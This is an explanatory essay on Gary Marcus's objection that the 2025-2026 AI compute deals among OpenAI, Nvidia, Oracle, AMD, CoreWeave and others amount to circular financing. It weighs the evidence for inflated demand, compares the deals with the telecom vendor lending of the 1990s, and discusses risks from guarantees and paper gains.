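# Gary Marcus's circular-financing objection to the AI compute deals

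## The 2025 compute deals and Marcus's objection to them

In September and October 2025, a few American technology companies announced contracts for computing power worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and had revenue of about $13 billion that year, was the buyer in most of them. Some of the sellers offered to help it pay. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and its rival AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire about a tenth of AMD's shares for almost nothing. Critics called such arrangements circular and saw them as signs of a financial bubble.

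Gary Marcus, one of these critics, is a cognitive scientist, professor emeritus at New York University and founder of two AI companies, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* (2025). He testified on AI oversight before the US Senate in 2023 and has long argued that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, are too unreliable to do what their makers promise.

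The debate about the deals involves three financial terms that people often confuse. *Vendor financing* is any loan, investment or guarantee by which a seller helps a customer pay for its products, such as AMD's grant of shares to OpenAI. *Circular financing* is the narrower case in which the seller's money reaches a customer that spends it, directly or through others, on the seller's products, as OpenAI would have done with Nvidia's $100 billion. *Round-tripping* is a deception in which a company sends money out and back to book sales that have no real purpose. Gizmodo raised that suspicion about the fall deals, though it granted that many of them looked mutually beneficial on their face. The Nvidia plan as announced was circular financing but not round-tripping, because chips that OpenAI installs and uses serve a real purpose.

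A *guarantee* is a promise to pay a customer's lease or debt if the customer cannot. In early November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might help finance the company's data centers with one. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, disowned the idea a day later, as Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported.

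### The deals

Oracle's came first. On 10 September 2025 the company's shares rose 36%, its largest one-day gain ever, after it reported $455 billion in *remaining performance obligations*. The phrase, which investors shorten to backlog, means revenue that a company has under contract but has not yet earned. Nolan (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the ‘AI bubble’*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that most of the backlog came from a single customer: OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power over five years. An Economist article of the same month, *Circular thinking*, gave the physical terms as 4.5 gigawatts of data-center capacity, starting in 2027. (The industry measures data centers by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.)

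Spread evenly, the contract would cost OpenAI $60 billion a year, five times the $12 billion of annualized revenue that Nolan gave for the company at the time. Oracle's finances were stretched too. The *hyperscalers* (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google) can fund construction with cash from their big existing businesses, but Oracle borrowed, launching an $18 billion bond sale on 24 September.

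Two days before that bond sale, OpenAI and Nvidia had announced a plan for OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed" (OpenAI, 2025). The companies expected to deploy the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026. OpenAI would therefore have to put Nvidia's machines into service to receive each part of the money, about $10 billion a gigawatt if the parts were equal.

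That is much less than a gigawatt costs. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025), in *28 September 2025*, thought the whole 10 gigawatts could cost $500–600 billion, and remarked that the plan looked a lot like vendor financing. On Evans's figures, Nvidia's contribution would cover between a sixth and a fifth of the bill. OpenAI would still have to find $400 billion or more elsewhere, so a critic who describes the company as simply spending Nvidia's money leaves out most of the funding.

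AMD followed on 6 October. It issued OpenAI a *warrant*, a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares. Tom's Hardware reported the price as one cent a share, which would let OpenAI acquire about 10% of AMD for $1.6 million. But according to OpenAI, the first portion vests, or becomes usable, only when it deploys its first gigawatt of AMD chips, and the rest vests as its purchases grow to six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach certain targets, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones. AMD published the same terms.

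Evans (2025), in *12 October 2025*, estimated that the warrant could be worth perhaps $75 billion, or about $470 a share, well above AMD's share price at the time. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, expected tens of billions of dollars in revenue from the deal over five years, and Tom's Hardware guessed more than $60 billion. If the $75 billion and $60 billion estimates both held, AMD's shareholders would be giving OpenAI stock worth about as much as OpenAI paid for the chips. They might not mind, since the warrant only reaches that value if their own shares have risen steeply. The seller carries part of the buyer's cost in both the AMD and Nvidia deals, although, as Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025) note in *Dizzying deal delirium*, the customer takes a stake in its supplier in the AMD deal, while the supplier takes a stake in its customer in the Nvidia deal.

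The remaining deal involves CoreWeave, a *neocloud*, or newer company that mainly rents out AI chips. Nvidia sells CoreWeave its chips and owns about 5% of it, as the Institute for New Economic Thinking noted. In September 2025 Nvidia also committed to buying $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's cloud capacity, a figure a Bloomberg reporter gave in a broadcast transcribed by the forum user I Cast Fist. Nvidia is thus CoreWeave's supplier, part-owner and customer. OpenAI agreed to pay CoreWeave as much as $22.4 billion for computing power and had received $350 million of CoreWeave equity before that company's stock-market listing, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion.

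### One loop, and how firm its links were

In a Bloomberg article excerpted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI and Nvidia Are at the Centre of a Trillion-Dollar Circular Investment*, Emily Forgash and Agnee Ghosh described the loop that drew the most comment. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing power, and Oracle fills data centers with Nvidia's chips to supply it. Nvidia books the chip sales as revenue, which supports its share price and its capacity to invest again. Gizmodo put the sums at $100 billion from Nvidia to OpenAI, $300 billion from OpenAI to Oracle and $40 billion from Oracle to Nvidia.

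The sums differ in size and fall due at different times, and OpenAI has other income and other investors, so the deals do not simply pass the same money around. The payments do, however, depend on one another. MishTalk's *Circular Investment Deals in AI Look Similar to the Dot-Com Bubble* quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying that it was far from clear how OpenAI would find the money to pay Oracle, or whether it still could if Nvidia's investment failed to arrive, and that a shortfall might leave Oracle with less to spend on Nvidia's chips. A failure at any point in this chain would therefore affect Nvidia, whose investment started it.

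Nvidia's link to OpenAI was the weakest, because neither side had bound itself. The two companies had signed a letter of intent. In its press release, Nvidia spoke of finalizing the details "in the coming weeks" and listed the $100 billion among its forward-looking statements, as an "intent to invest". AMD had actually issued its warrant, so it would owe OpenAI the shares if the conditions were met. Tom's Hardware described OpenAI as committed in return to the full 6 gigawatts, bought directly or through cloud companies, but AMD and OpenAI did not disclose the exact financial terms, including anything OpenAI would owe if it stopped after the first gigawatt.

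Oracle had a contract, since it could not have counted the money as backlog without one, though Nolan pointed out that customers can delay, renegotiate or cancel parts of such commitments. Nvidia already held its CoreWeave shares and had made a firm commitment to buy CoreWeave capacity. But nobody had promised to pay the $100 billion that made the arrangement look circular in the first place.

### What Marcus wrote, and when

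Marcus had been warning of a bubble since 2023. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 met a cool reception, *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) presented him as a critic whom events were proving right. So he had a settled view of the industry's finances before any of the fall deals, and his first response to them was not about circularity.

Marcus objected to the Oracle contract in *Peak bubble*, a post of 11 September, the day after Oracle's shares jumped and eleven days before Nvidia's announcement. He argued that OpenAI had nowhere near $300 billion and, by its own projection, would make no profit until 2030, while Oracle lacked the chips to fulfill the contract and the cash to buy them. He called the deal "apparently non-binding" and wrote that he would be astounded if Oracle ever collected the full sum.

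"Non-binding" seems too strong for a contract that Oracle had put in its backlog, though OpenAI did not publicly confirm the deal until 23 September, after Marcus wrote. The point about money is stronger, and people who did not object to the technology made it too. Nolan quotes Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, who said he was "not an AI bubble person" but found investors' confusion very understandable. The technology writer Ed Zitron, who is as skeptical as Marcus, estimated that OpenAI needed $250 billion of new funding over four years and said that Oracle could not physically build the data centers in time.

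*Peak bubble* also claims more broadly that the total value of technology companies far exceeds what they are ever likely to deliver. Marcus supports this with an email from an investor, who reasoned that if Oracle were really going to take all this cloud business, the shares of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave should have fallen by an equivalent amount. Instead, nearly all of them rose, CoreWeave's by 20%. The investor assumes that the companies are dividing a fixed amount of business. Shareholders could consistently bid up every cloud company if they read the contract as news that the whole market would be larger. They would then be relying on the contract as evidence of demand, and the strength of that evidence depends on where the buyer's money comes from.

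Marcus did not take up that question when the Nvidia deal was announced. The archive page of Marcus (2025) lists a post on international limits for AI on 22 September, the day of the announcement, and another two days later on why companies get so little return from generative AI. In the second, he cites an MIT finding that 95% of organizations saw no measurable return on their investment, and a survey of 1,150 American employees in which 40% had received "workslop", poor-quality work made with AI, in the past month.

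Others had made the circularity point by then. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, said as soon as the deal was announced that it would worsen worries about the "circular dynamics" of Nvidia investing in companies it supplies. Axios' *Nvidia's $100B OpenAI investment fuels AI bubble fears* (2025) cited more critics on 25 September, as well as analysts who saw nothing wrong. Three days later, Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, asked how much of the AI boom was Nvidia's own cash coming back to it. The suspicion was older than these articles, since Forgash and Ghosh mention "whispers" about Nvidia's dealmaking for much of the boom.

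Marcus's earliest known remark on circular financing is one line in his post *Could China devastate the US without firing a shot?*, where he wrote that the industry had entered an era of "extreme financial interdependence and circular investment". The post was out by 13 November 2025, when Naked Capitalism's *Has Ed Zitron Found the Fatal Flaw with OpenAI* (2025) recommended it. Marcus did not develop the point there, and the post is mainly about the lack of a *moat*, a lasting advantage that keeps rivals from competing away a company's profits. He argues that because every large developer follows the same method, they all end up with similar products and cut prices against one another, and that cheap Chinese models could eliminate the remaining profits.

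In early November, Marcus returned to OpenAI's solvency in *OpenAI probably can’t make ends meet. That’s where you come in*, comparing the company's $1.4 trillion of obligations with its $13 billion of revenue. The investor Brad Gerstner had put the same comparison to Altman, who replied that revenue was above $13 billion and growing steeply, and that OpenAI was betting it would keep growing. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the obligations fall due over multiple years and the revenue is for one. Still, Altman's answer implies that OpenAI could not meet its obligations from what it was then earning. Marcus worried that taxpayers would end up covering the difference.

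Marcus did not apply the term "circular financing" to the Nvidia deal until February 2026. *Is the Great AI meltdown imminent?* (Marcus, 2026) called it the big economic news of 2025 in AI, just as Nvidia appeared to be retreating from its $100 billion. He took his definition from the Guardian: an arrangement by which the chipmaker would supply OpenAI with huge sums that would largely go toward buying the chipmaker's own chips. This definition covers cash moving between two parties. The Oracle contract is circular on that definition only through Nvidia's part in the chain, and AMD's warrant fits only loosely because it pays in shares.

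Marcus had one complaint about the Guardian's coverage, which asked who would now pay for AI's expansion. He answered that perhaps no one would, and that the expansion might not happen at all if the deal's collapse caused OpenAI to fail.

### The argument in steps

Marcus has never laid the objection out as one argument. Put together from posts and interviews over about three years, it runs as follows.

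1. The buyers cannot pay for what they have ordered out of their earnings. Marcus states this about OpenAI in *Peak bubble* and again in November 2025.
2. The sellers supply part of the money. He states this about Nvidia in February 2026.
3. The orders therefore overstate *independent demand*, which is what customers would buy if the seller gave them no financial help. This step is a reconstruction.
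4. The market values of the sellers rest on those orders. Marcus states this about Oracle in *Peak bubble*, and in June 2026 he extended it to OpenAI's suppliers generally.
5. The technology will not earn enough to justify those values. He has stated this since 2023.
6. So the boom is a *bubble*, a state in which prices or investment rest on expected earnings that are unlikely to arrive, and not the eve of *transformative AI*, meaning AI able to change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The first half is his own conclusion in *Peak bubble*. The second half, as an inference from the financing, is a reconstruction.

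Other writers have stated the third step explicitly. Mind Matters (2025) argued that OpenAI inflates demand for cloud services and Nvidia's chips by pricing its products far below cost, and described circular financing as the latest such "sleight of hand". NextDraft's *Circle Perk* quotes Bloomberg on the fear that the web of deals was "artificially propping up" the boom. After the AMD deal, Semafor's *OpenAI’s massive spending raises sustainability questions* (2025) reported warnings about suppliers that prop up money-losing customers. Marcus comes closest to this step in his reply to the Guardian. It can fairly be read to mean that if the expansion might not happen without Nvidia's money, a good part of the demand behind it was never independent, but he does not say so explicitly, and analysts dispute the step itself.

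The fourth step is in some tension with Marcus's post on China, where he predicted that generative AI would become a commodity that "never makes much money for anyone other than chip companies". In June 2026 he said that the suppliers' values rest to a significant degree on an expected "immense demand for chips and data centres" from OpenAI, and The Next Web (2026) named Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave as the companies exposed. Both statements can be true if Nvidia stays profitable while its shares fall. But a collapse in AI developers' profits and a collapse in chip sales are separate predictions, and the circular-financing argument depends on the second.

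The last step comes from Marcus's 2023 essay *What If Generative AI Turned Out to Be a Dud?*, which doesn't rely on financing. It argues that if nobody can fix hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with full confidence, generative AI probably won't make a trillion dollars a year, and so probably won't have the impact people expect. But Marcus has allowed that weak earnings don't rule out a large effect on the world. In his post on China, he grants that if generative AI "really were magic", running it on Chinese servers might still be a big win for civilization, however badly American investors did.

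The conclusion that there is a bubble does not strictly need steps 2 and 3 either. *Peak bubble* reaches it without them, citing a buyer that cannot pay, a share price based on the assumption that it will, and a technology that Marcus expects to disappoint. The circularity helps answer one particular defense of the boom. A defender can say that companies with so much at stake would not place or accept such orders without good reason to expect the revenue, so the orders are themselves evidence against Marcus. That evidence is weaker when the seller has put up part of the buyer's money, because the order then reflects the seller's hopes as well as the customer's needs. How much weaker depends on the share of the money that comes from sellers, which was at most a fifth in the largest of the deals, according to Evans's figures.

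## Whether seller financing makes demand look larger than it is

A seller that helps a customer pay reports the sale like any other. When Nvidia buys $10 billion of OpenAI's shares, it records no expense, because it has exchanged cash for an asset with the same stated value. It then records $35 billion of revenue when it delivers $35 billion of chips to OpenAI. If Nvidia had cut its price by $10 billion instead of investing, it would have ended up with the same net cash but reported only $25 billion of revenue.

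Both sets of accounts are accurate as long as the shares are worth $10 billion. If the shares turn out to be worthless, Nvidia has in effect sold the chips for $25 billion. But it would leave its past revenue unchanged and record the missing $10 billion as an investment loss, possibly years later. OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so in the meantime Nvidia's shareholders couldn't see the decline in a daily price.

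Nvidia told the research firm Bernstein that OpenAI would not use the investment for "direct purchases" of Nvidia's products, according to Axios. This assurance matters less than it seems to, because spending Nvidia's money on buildings and power frees OpenAI's other money for chips. OpenAI can also get chips indirectly by renting them from a company like Oracle.

### The $10-to-$35 example

The figures above come from New Street Research, which estimated that OpenAI would spend $35 on buying or leasing Nvidia's chips for every $10 Nvidia invested. A Barclays analyst's estimate, reported by TipRanks, implies about the same ratio. The analyst put Nvidia's revenue at $35 billion or more per gigawatt, and Nvidia planned to invest about $10 billion per gigawatt.

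At that ratio, the full $100 billion implies $350 billion of chip spending, and Nvidia would have funded about 29% of it. (That is more than its share of the whole project, which also includes land, buildings and power.)

The inflation in demand is the difference between what OpenAI ordered and what it would have ordered without Nvidia's help, and nobody can observe the second amount. If OpenAI could have raised the $100 billion from other investors on similar terms, it would have bought the same chips, and the inflation is zero. If the other investors came in only because Nvidia did, OpenAI might have bought nothing without Nvidia, and the inflation could be the whole $350 billion. The inflation is $100 billion, or 29% of the orders, only if everyone else would have paid the other $250 billion regardless and nobody would have taken Nvidia's place.

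Interest rates suggest that Nvidia's influence goes beyond the cash it puts in. Startups that build data centers have often had to borrow at rates as high as 15%, Kahn reported, while a company like Microsoft might pay 6% to 9%. With Nvidia as a shareholder, OpenAI and CoreWeave could borrow at rates closer to Microsoft's. On $10 billion of debt, the difference between 15% and 9% is $600 million a year. A data center that can afford 9% interest but not 15% gets built only with Nvidia's backing, even if Nvidia contributes a small part of the money.

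If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, financing OpenAI doesn't inflate its total sales, because other customers would have bought any chips OpenAI couldn't afford. The Barclays analyst, however, called the revenue from the deal entirely incremental, meaning it would come on top of what Wall Street already expected. The analyst meant this as a reason to buy Nvidia's shares, but a critic could reasonably ask how much of that extra revenue would exist without Nvidia's money.

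Nvidia's retreat from the $100 billion plan in early 2026 could have shown whether OpenAI would keep ordering without that money. But Nvidia went on helping in other ways, including a guarantee of up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data center in Ohio, reported in August (Fortune, 2026). Other investors also put in very large sums. The Japanese investment company SoftBank has committed nearly $65 billion to OpenAI, according to *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가*, a Korean analysis of circular deals (Lee, 2026). But SoftBank isn't a complete outsider, because OpenAI pays some of its data-center rent to one of SoftBank's affiliates, an energy company.

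### AMD's discount

AMD's warrant works as a discount paid in shares. The shares vest only after deployment, so OpenAI has to fund its first purchases from other sources, though it could then sell the shares to help pay for later ones.

US accounting rules generally require a company to subtract from its revenue the value of shares it gives a customer, but not the value of an investment like Nvidia's. The rules use the shares' value on the day of the grant. AMD's warrant depends on a much higher share price, so on that day it was worth far less than the $75 billion Evans thought it might reach. AMD's reported revenue could therefore still make the deal look better for its shareholders than it was.

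AMD had good reason to pay for a large customer while it tried to catch up with Nvidia, given the revenue Lisa Su expected in return. The discount probably makes OpenAI buy more AMD chips than it would at full price, but so does any price cut, and people don't usually call the resulting demand fake. Akamai, a cloud company, made a similar deal in September 2026 with Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Lee reported that Akamai gave Anthropic warrants for about 5% of Akamai's shares along with a seven-year contract worth $11.6 billion. About 2% vested with the contract, and roughly another 1% vests with each additional $3 billion of purchases.

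### The case for ordinary vendor financing

The economics writer Noah Smith gave the fullest defense of the deals in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025), an essay that Asia Times reprinted. He compared them with General Motors lending its customers the money to buy cars they already want. Smith did not regard the deals as round-tripping, because OpenAI likewise needs chips to sell its services and the payments for chips flow in one direction.

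Smith explains why Nvidia would pay at all by pointing to its *cost of capital*, the return it has to offer people who lend to it or buy its shares. Nvidia was worth about nine times as much as OpenAI and could raise money much more cheaply, so it made sense for Nvidia to raise the money and pass it on. Helping OpenAI grow would also make Nvidia less dependent on the four buyers that had supplied more than half of its revenue in the first quarter of 2025.

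This is a good answer to the suspicion that a company with strong demand would never need to fund its buyers, because a young private company can have excellent prospects and still be unable to borrow $100 billion. The comparison with General Motors is weaker. A carmaker lends to many households, whose wages mostly come from other employers. Nvidia is funding a few companies that can repay it only if demand for AI is as strong as their orders suggest, and the dispute is about whether it is that strong.

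Nvidia also has a reason to invest that an ordinary investor lacks, because it profits from the chips OpenAI buys. By New Street's ratio, each $10 Nvidia invests comes with $35 of chip sales. Nvidia recovers the $10 if its margin on those sales is at least 29%, and its gross margin in 2025 was around 70%. If the sales would not have happened otherwise, and OpenAI pays for the chips up front, Nvidia profits overall even if its OpenAI shares become worthless. The other investors, who supplied the remaining $25, would bear most of the loss. Nvidia's willingness to invest is therefore weak evidence that it expects OpenAI to succeed. Leasing would change this, because Nvidia would still own the chips if OpenAI stopped paying. Kahn reported that the 2025 plan involved leases.

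Smith also doubted that the deals could fool anyone, because Nvidia is a public company under intense scrutiny and its share price showed no visible jump after the announcement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shows Us The Money*, put the rise at about 4.5%, which looks small on a chart but is a great deal of money for the world's most valuable company. Investors can also examine only what companies disclose. Kahn noted that many of Nvidia's deals are too small for it to report individually, though together they may be significant. Morgan Stanley's *AI: Mapping Circularity* (2025) called for more disclosure of how suppliers fund their customers. In 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, wrote in its annual report that the terms of such deals are "typically poorly disclosed", as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Nvidia still doesn't publish the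 share of its revenue that comes from customers it has funded.

Max Kettner, a strategist at the bank HSBC, was less worried still. "That's the nature of business," he told Axios. If Nvidia is paying its customers to buy, he argued, it can stop in three years once the spending has gone too far. Kettner may be right that Nvidia could get out in time, but he grants that its money might push spending too far, which is close to what the critics claim.

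The clearest cases of inflated demand are among the neoclouds that buy Nvidia's chips and sell computing power back to Nvidia. Kahn estimated that CoreWeave had spent about $7.5 billion on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had agreed to spend $1.3 billion on CoreWeave's services over four years, and it later made a $6.3 billion commitment to buy any capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others. Nvidia also agreed to pay another neocloud, Lambda, $1.3 billion over four years to rent back about 10,000 Nvidia chips, which Lambda had bought with loans secured on the chips. That comes to about $130,000 a chip, while Kahn put the price of Nvidia's H100 model at about $30,000. The rent also has to cover electricity, buildings and staff, and Nvidia may well need the computing power for its own research. But because this rent comes from Nvidia, counting it as demand from outside companies would overstate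 how much they want AI chips.

### The comparison with Lucent, Nortel and Cisco

In the late 1990s, telecom equipment makers lent money to new network operators, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. The investor Tomasz Tunguz put Lucent's lending commitments at $8.1 billion, Nortel's at $3.1 billion and Cisco's at $2.4 billion. Lucent's commitments equaled about 21% of its 1999 revenue of $37.9 billion. By 2002, its revenue had fallen 69% from its 1999 level. According to Kahn, the five largest equipment makers had provided customer financing worth more than 123% of their combined earnings.

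Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI was larger in proportion, at about three-quarters of its revenue in the previous fiscal year, although Nvidia would have paid the money over several years while its sales grew. According to Lee's reading of its quarterly report, Nvidia held stakes in other companies worth $93.9 billion by July 2026, up from $35.1 billion in January. Francis's online map of the deals, *Is there an AI bubble?*, gives $99 billion. Either figure is about a quarter of a year's revenue at Nvidia's mid-2026 pace, slightly above Lucent's ratio. The two companies' ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the value of Nvidia's stakes includes any rise in share prices since it bought them, and some of the companies, such as Intel, are not mainly customers.

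The technology analyst Azeem Azhar, whom Smith quotes, made the best-known argument that the telecom precedent doesn't apply. In October 2025 he pointed out that Nvidia and the large technology companies mostly buy shares in their customers, whereas Lucent and Nortel made loans. A customer doesn't have to repay an investment in its shares, so it can survive a bad year that would have bankrupted an indebted network operator. Azhar also argued that companies use AI chips almost as soon as they switch them on, while much of the fiber-optic cable from the 1990s lay unused for years. He cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that circular arrangements would make up less than 15% of Nvidia's 2027 revenue.

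Whether the seller provides money through shares or loans affects how a bust would unfold more than whether demand is inflated, because an order that depends on the seller's money does so in either case. Shares are no safer for the seller, since lenders get paid before shareholders when a company fails. The industry has also borrowed much more since Azhar wrote. Lee reported that Morgan Stanley counted about $450 billion of AI-related bonds issued worldwide by early September 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

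Azhar's point about usage is better evidence. The chips are plainly in use, unlike the telecom cable that lay idle. Some telecom companies even traded capacity that neither side needed. An essay in Asia Times describes how Global Crossing and Qwest swapped roughly equal amounts at about the same time and both booked revenue. The AI deals don't resemble those swaps. Still, heavy use doesn't prove that demand is independent if the price is too low to cover costs, because investors, including the sellers, are then paying part of each customer's bill.

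By August 2026 some critics saw the sellers' growing role as a rebuttal to the defenders. Wall Street firms had proposed a $500 billion AI lending program with Nvidia's direct involvement. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) argued that lenders would not need Nvidia if the projects had proven cash flows, and that the industry's plans had outgrown what its customers were able or willing to finance conventionally. Only unwillingness would suggest that demand is weak, because Smith's explanation covers customers that are unable to borrow enough.

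### What the BIS counted

The most systematic evidence on these relationships is a BIS study from October 2026, *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Zhang 2026). It found that 55.2% of the investment in AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms, and that 28.7% of AI firms' own investment deals, by value, went to other AI firms. According to Lee, the study covered 1,246 firms and 972 investment relationships. Lee also reported that 16.1% of investments by one AI firm in another by number, but 46.4% by value, were between firms that also had a supply relationship, so the overlap between investment and supply is concentrated in the largest deals.

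If the 55.2% is also by value, multiplying the two figures implies that about a quarter of all the money invested in AI firms came from other AI firms that were also their suppliers or customers. A share that large would make it hard to dismiss circular financing as a few odd deals that caught the press's attention.

But Zhang's percentages measure investment, and the dispute is about orders. They don't measure how much of the money went back to the investor as purchases, or how much the recipients would have bought without it. A lab that received $1 billion from a supplier and spent $10 billion of revenue from its customers on that supplier's chips would count toward the overlap just as much as a lab with no customers. Lee noted that the BIS itself recognized ordinary reasons for a supplier to invest in its customers, such as steadier demand for an expensive product and early knowledge of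 how fast a customer will grow. The data also stop in 2025, before most of the growth in Nvidia's stakes.

### What outside customers pay

AI labs' revenue from outside customers is a better guide to independent demand, and it has grown very quickly. Lee cites people close to OpenAI who put its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at close to $70 billion by late September 2026. Its revenue in all of 2025 was about $13 billion. According to Francis, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in its most recent quarter, a pace of $68 billion a year.

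The average annual payment under the Oracle contract, once five times OpenAI's annual revenue, is now less than that revenue. OpenAI also has many other expenses to cover, but Marcus's claim that the company had nowhere near enough money was much stronger in September 2025 than it is now.

The labs have also ordered far more. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing power, with about half due before the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that half comes to roughly $110 billion a year, so Anthropic's revenue has to grow by more than 50% just to pay for computing. At its recent growth rate, that would not take long. If growth stalls, Anthropic will need investors to cover the difference. Its investors include two of its suppliers, Microsoft and Nvidia, and it agreed to buy more from each, as DW reported.

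The sellers' backlogs depend heavily on a few such customers. Oracle's had reached $638 billion by July 2026, and OpenAI accounted for about half, according to an assessment by the rating agency S&P that Lee cites. In September 2025, OpenAI's share was about two-thirds of a $455 billion total. On these rounded figures, most of the growth since then has come from other customers. This makes Oracle's dependence on OpenAI slightly less worrying, though the new orders are independent evidence of demand only if those customers aren't also relying on a supplier's money.

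Most of Nvidia's sales did not involve its own financing. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Tesla supplied over 40% of its revenue in 2025, by Axios's count. UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* expected the four largest technology companies to have $203 billion in free cash flow in 2025 after spending on data centers. These figures are strong evidence against the view that Nvidia is mostly funding purchases of its own chips.

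This reply is weaker against the broader worry about demand, because the hyperscalers own stakes in labs that rent their computing power. The BIS's 2026 annual report treated this arrangement, rather than Nvidia's, as the leading example of circular financing. When Microsoft invests in a lab that rents Microsoft's data centers, it can pay Nvidia with money it earned from selling office software, so Nvidia has not financed its customer. But the order may still reflect what Microsoft expects AI to earn rather than what anyone outside the industry has yet paid for it.

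## Whether the deals are signs of a financial bubble

Someone who calls the AI boom a bubble may mean that share prices are too high, that the financing is fragile or that a crash is near. Any of these can be true without the others. Shares can stay overpriced for years if nothing forces their owners to sell, and a fairly priced company can fail if it has promised more cash than it can raise in a bad month. The circular deals are mainly evidence of fragility. They are relevant to share prices only if they have misled investors about demand, and they are little help in predicting when a crash might come.

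The European Central Bank's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* describes current valuations as dependent on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and warns that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge. This does not amount to calling the prices too high, since ambitious expectations are sometimes met.

The finance professor Aswath Damodaran similarly expected investors to know little about the AI labs. In *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) recalls arguing that the market would price Anthropic and OpenAI rather than value them. Valuing a company means estimating the cash it will eventually produce, while pricing it means applying a going rate to some popular measure, such as annualized revenue. Circular financing can distort such a price when the measure is a seller's orders, as it was for Oracle in September 2025, but distorts it much less when the measure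 is a lab's revenue from outside customers.

### How one failure would spread

If a customer fails, a supplier that has also funded it loses its investment at the same time as the customer's future orders. Suppose a chipmaker sells a lab $20 billion of chips a year at a gross margin of 75%, owns $10 billion of the lab's shares and has guaranteed $30 billion of its rent. If the lab fails, the chipmaker loses $15 billion a year of gross profit, writes off the $10 billion and owes the landlord up to $30 billion, less whatever a new tenant pays. New tenants might be scarce, because the lab's failure would put a great deal of computing power on the market. That spare capacity would also reduce other customers' need for new chips.

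Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the promise falls due when it is hardest to keep. Nvidia's agreement to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity carries the same risk, since CoreWeave will have the most left over when demand is weak. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* described such arrangements as fine unless one side has a problem, "in which case both of us have a problem". After Nvidia's shares fell in November 2026, Foroohar's *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (2026) compared the company's vendor financing to a Jenga tower.

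Nvidia could absorb a large loss. It earned $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so less than two quarters of profit at that rate would cover its biggest known guarantee, which is $105 billion. Its profit would be lower, though, if the customer's failure also cut its sales. The neoclouds, and the lenders who financed data centers relying on a lab's lease, have far fewer resources to cover a loss.

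Outsiders also struggle to find out who would bear the losses. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said on 16 November that AI companies' off-balance-sheet obligations exceeded $3 trillion and had grown faster than their recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Much of that total does not come from circular deals, because a company takes on the same kind of obligation when it leases a data center from an unrelated landlord.

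### Paper gains

Circular deals can also raise a supplier's reported profit before any customer has paid it. When a lab sells new shares at a higher price than before, a supplier that already owns some can generally revalue them at the new price and count the increase as profit. If the supplier paid $10 billion for its shares and the price doubles, it reports a gain of $10 billion without receiving any cash. The supplier may even be one of the buyers who set the new price. If the price later falls, the supplier reports a loss.

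In Anthropic's November 2026 share sale, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and several other technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares at the offer price, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), which relied on a Quartz summary of the prospectus. The group includes some of Anthropic's suppliers. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, giving the group a paper gain of about $4.4 billion if the purchase went ahead as planned.

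Paper gains on investments count toward a company's net income but not its revenue or operating income, so comparing net income with operating income gives a rough idea of their size. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia's net income was $59.7 billion, or 94% of its operating income of $63.7 billion. The 6% difference is too small to cover a normal tax bill, so other income probably added several billion dollars, and the rising value of Nvidia's AI stakes is a likely source. The proportion dropped to 84% in the next quarter. Paper gains may therefore have inflated Nvidia's profit in the July quarter, but they can't explain its sales growth.

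### From a $100 billion investment to a $105 billion guarantee

By early February 2026, Nvidia was hinting that it would put about $20 billion into OpenAI instead of $100 billion. Marcus wrote that the big economic news of 2026 was that circular financing was "poised to collapse".

Marcus was right that the $100 billion plan of 2025 would not survive in its original form, but supplier financing kept growing. Nvidia's stakes in other companies nearly tripled between January and July. In July, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported, according to Axios, that Nvidia was considering a guarantee of $250 billion for an OpenAI data center in southern Ohio, and perhaps also financing OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia's chips. Together these would have been six times the size of the 2025 plan.

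Investors reacted badly. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in a morning. The price of credit default swaps on its bonds, which work like insurance against a default, made its largest jump within a day since they began trading actively the previous November. In August, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments, about two-fifths of the sum in the July reports.

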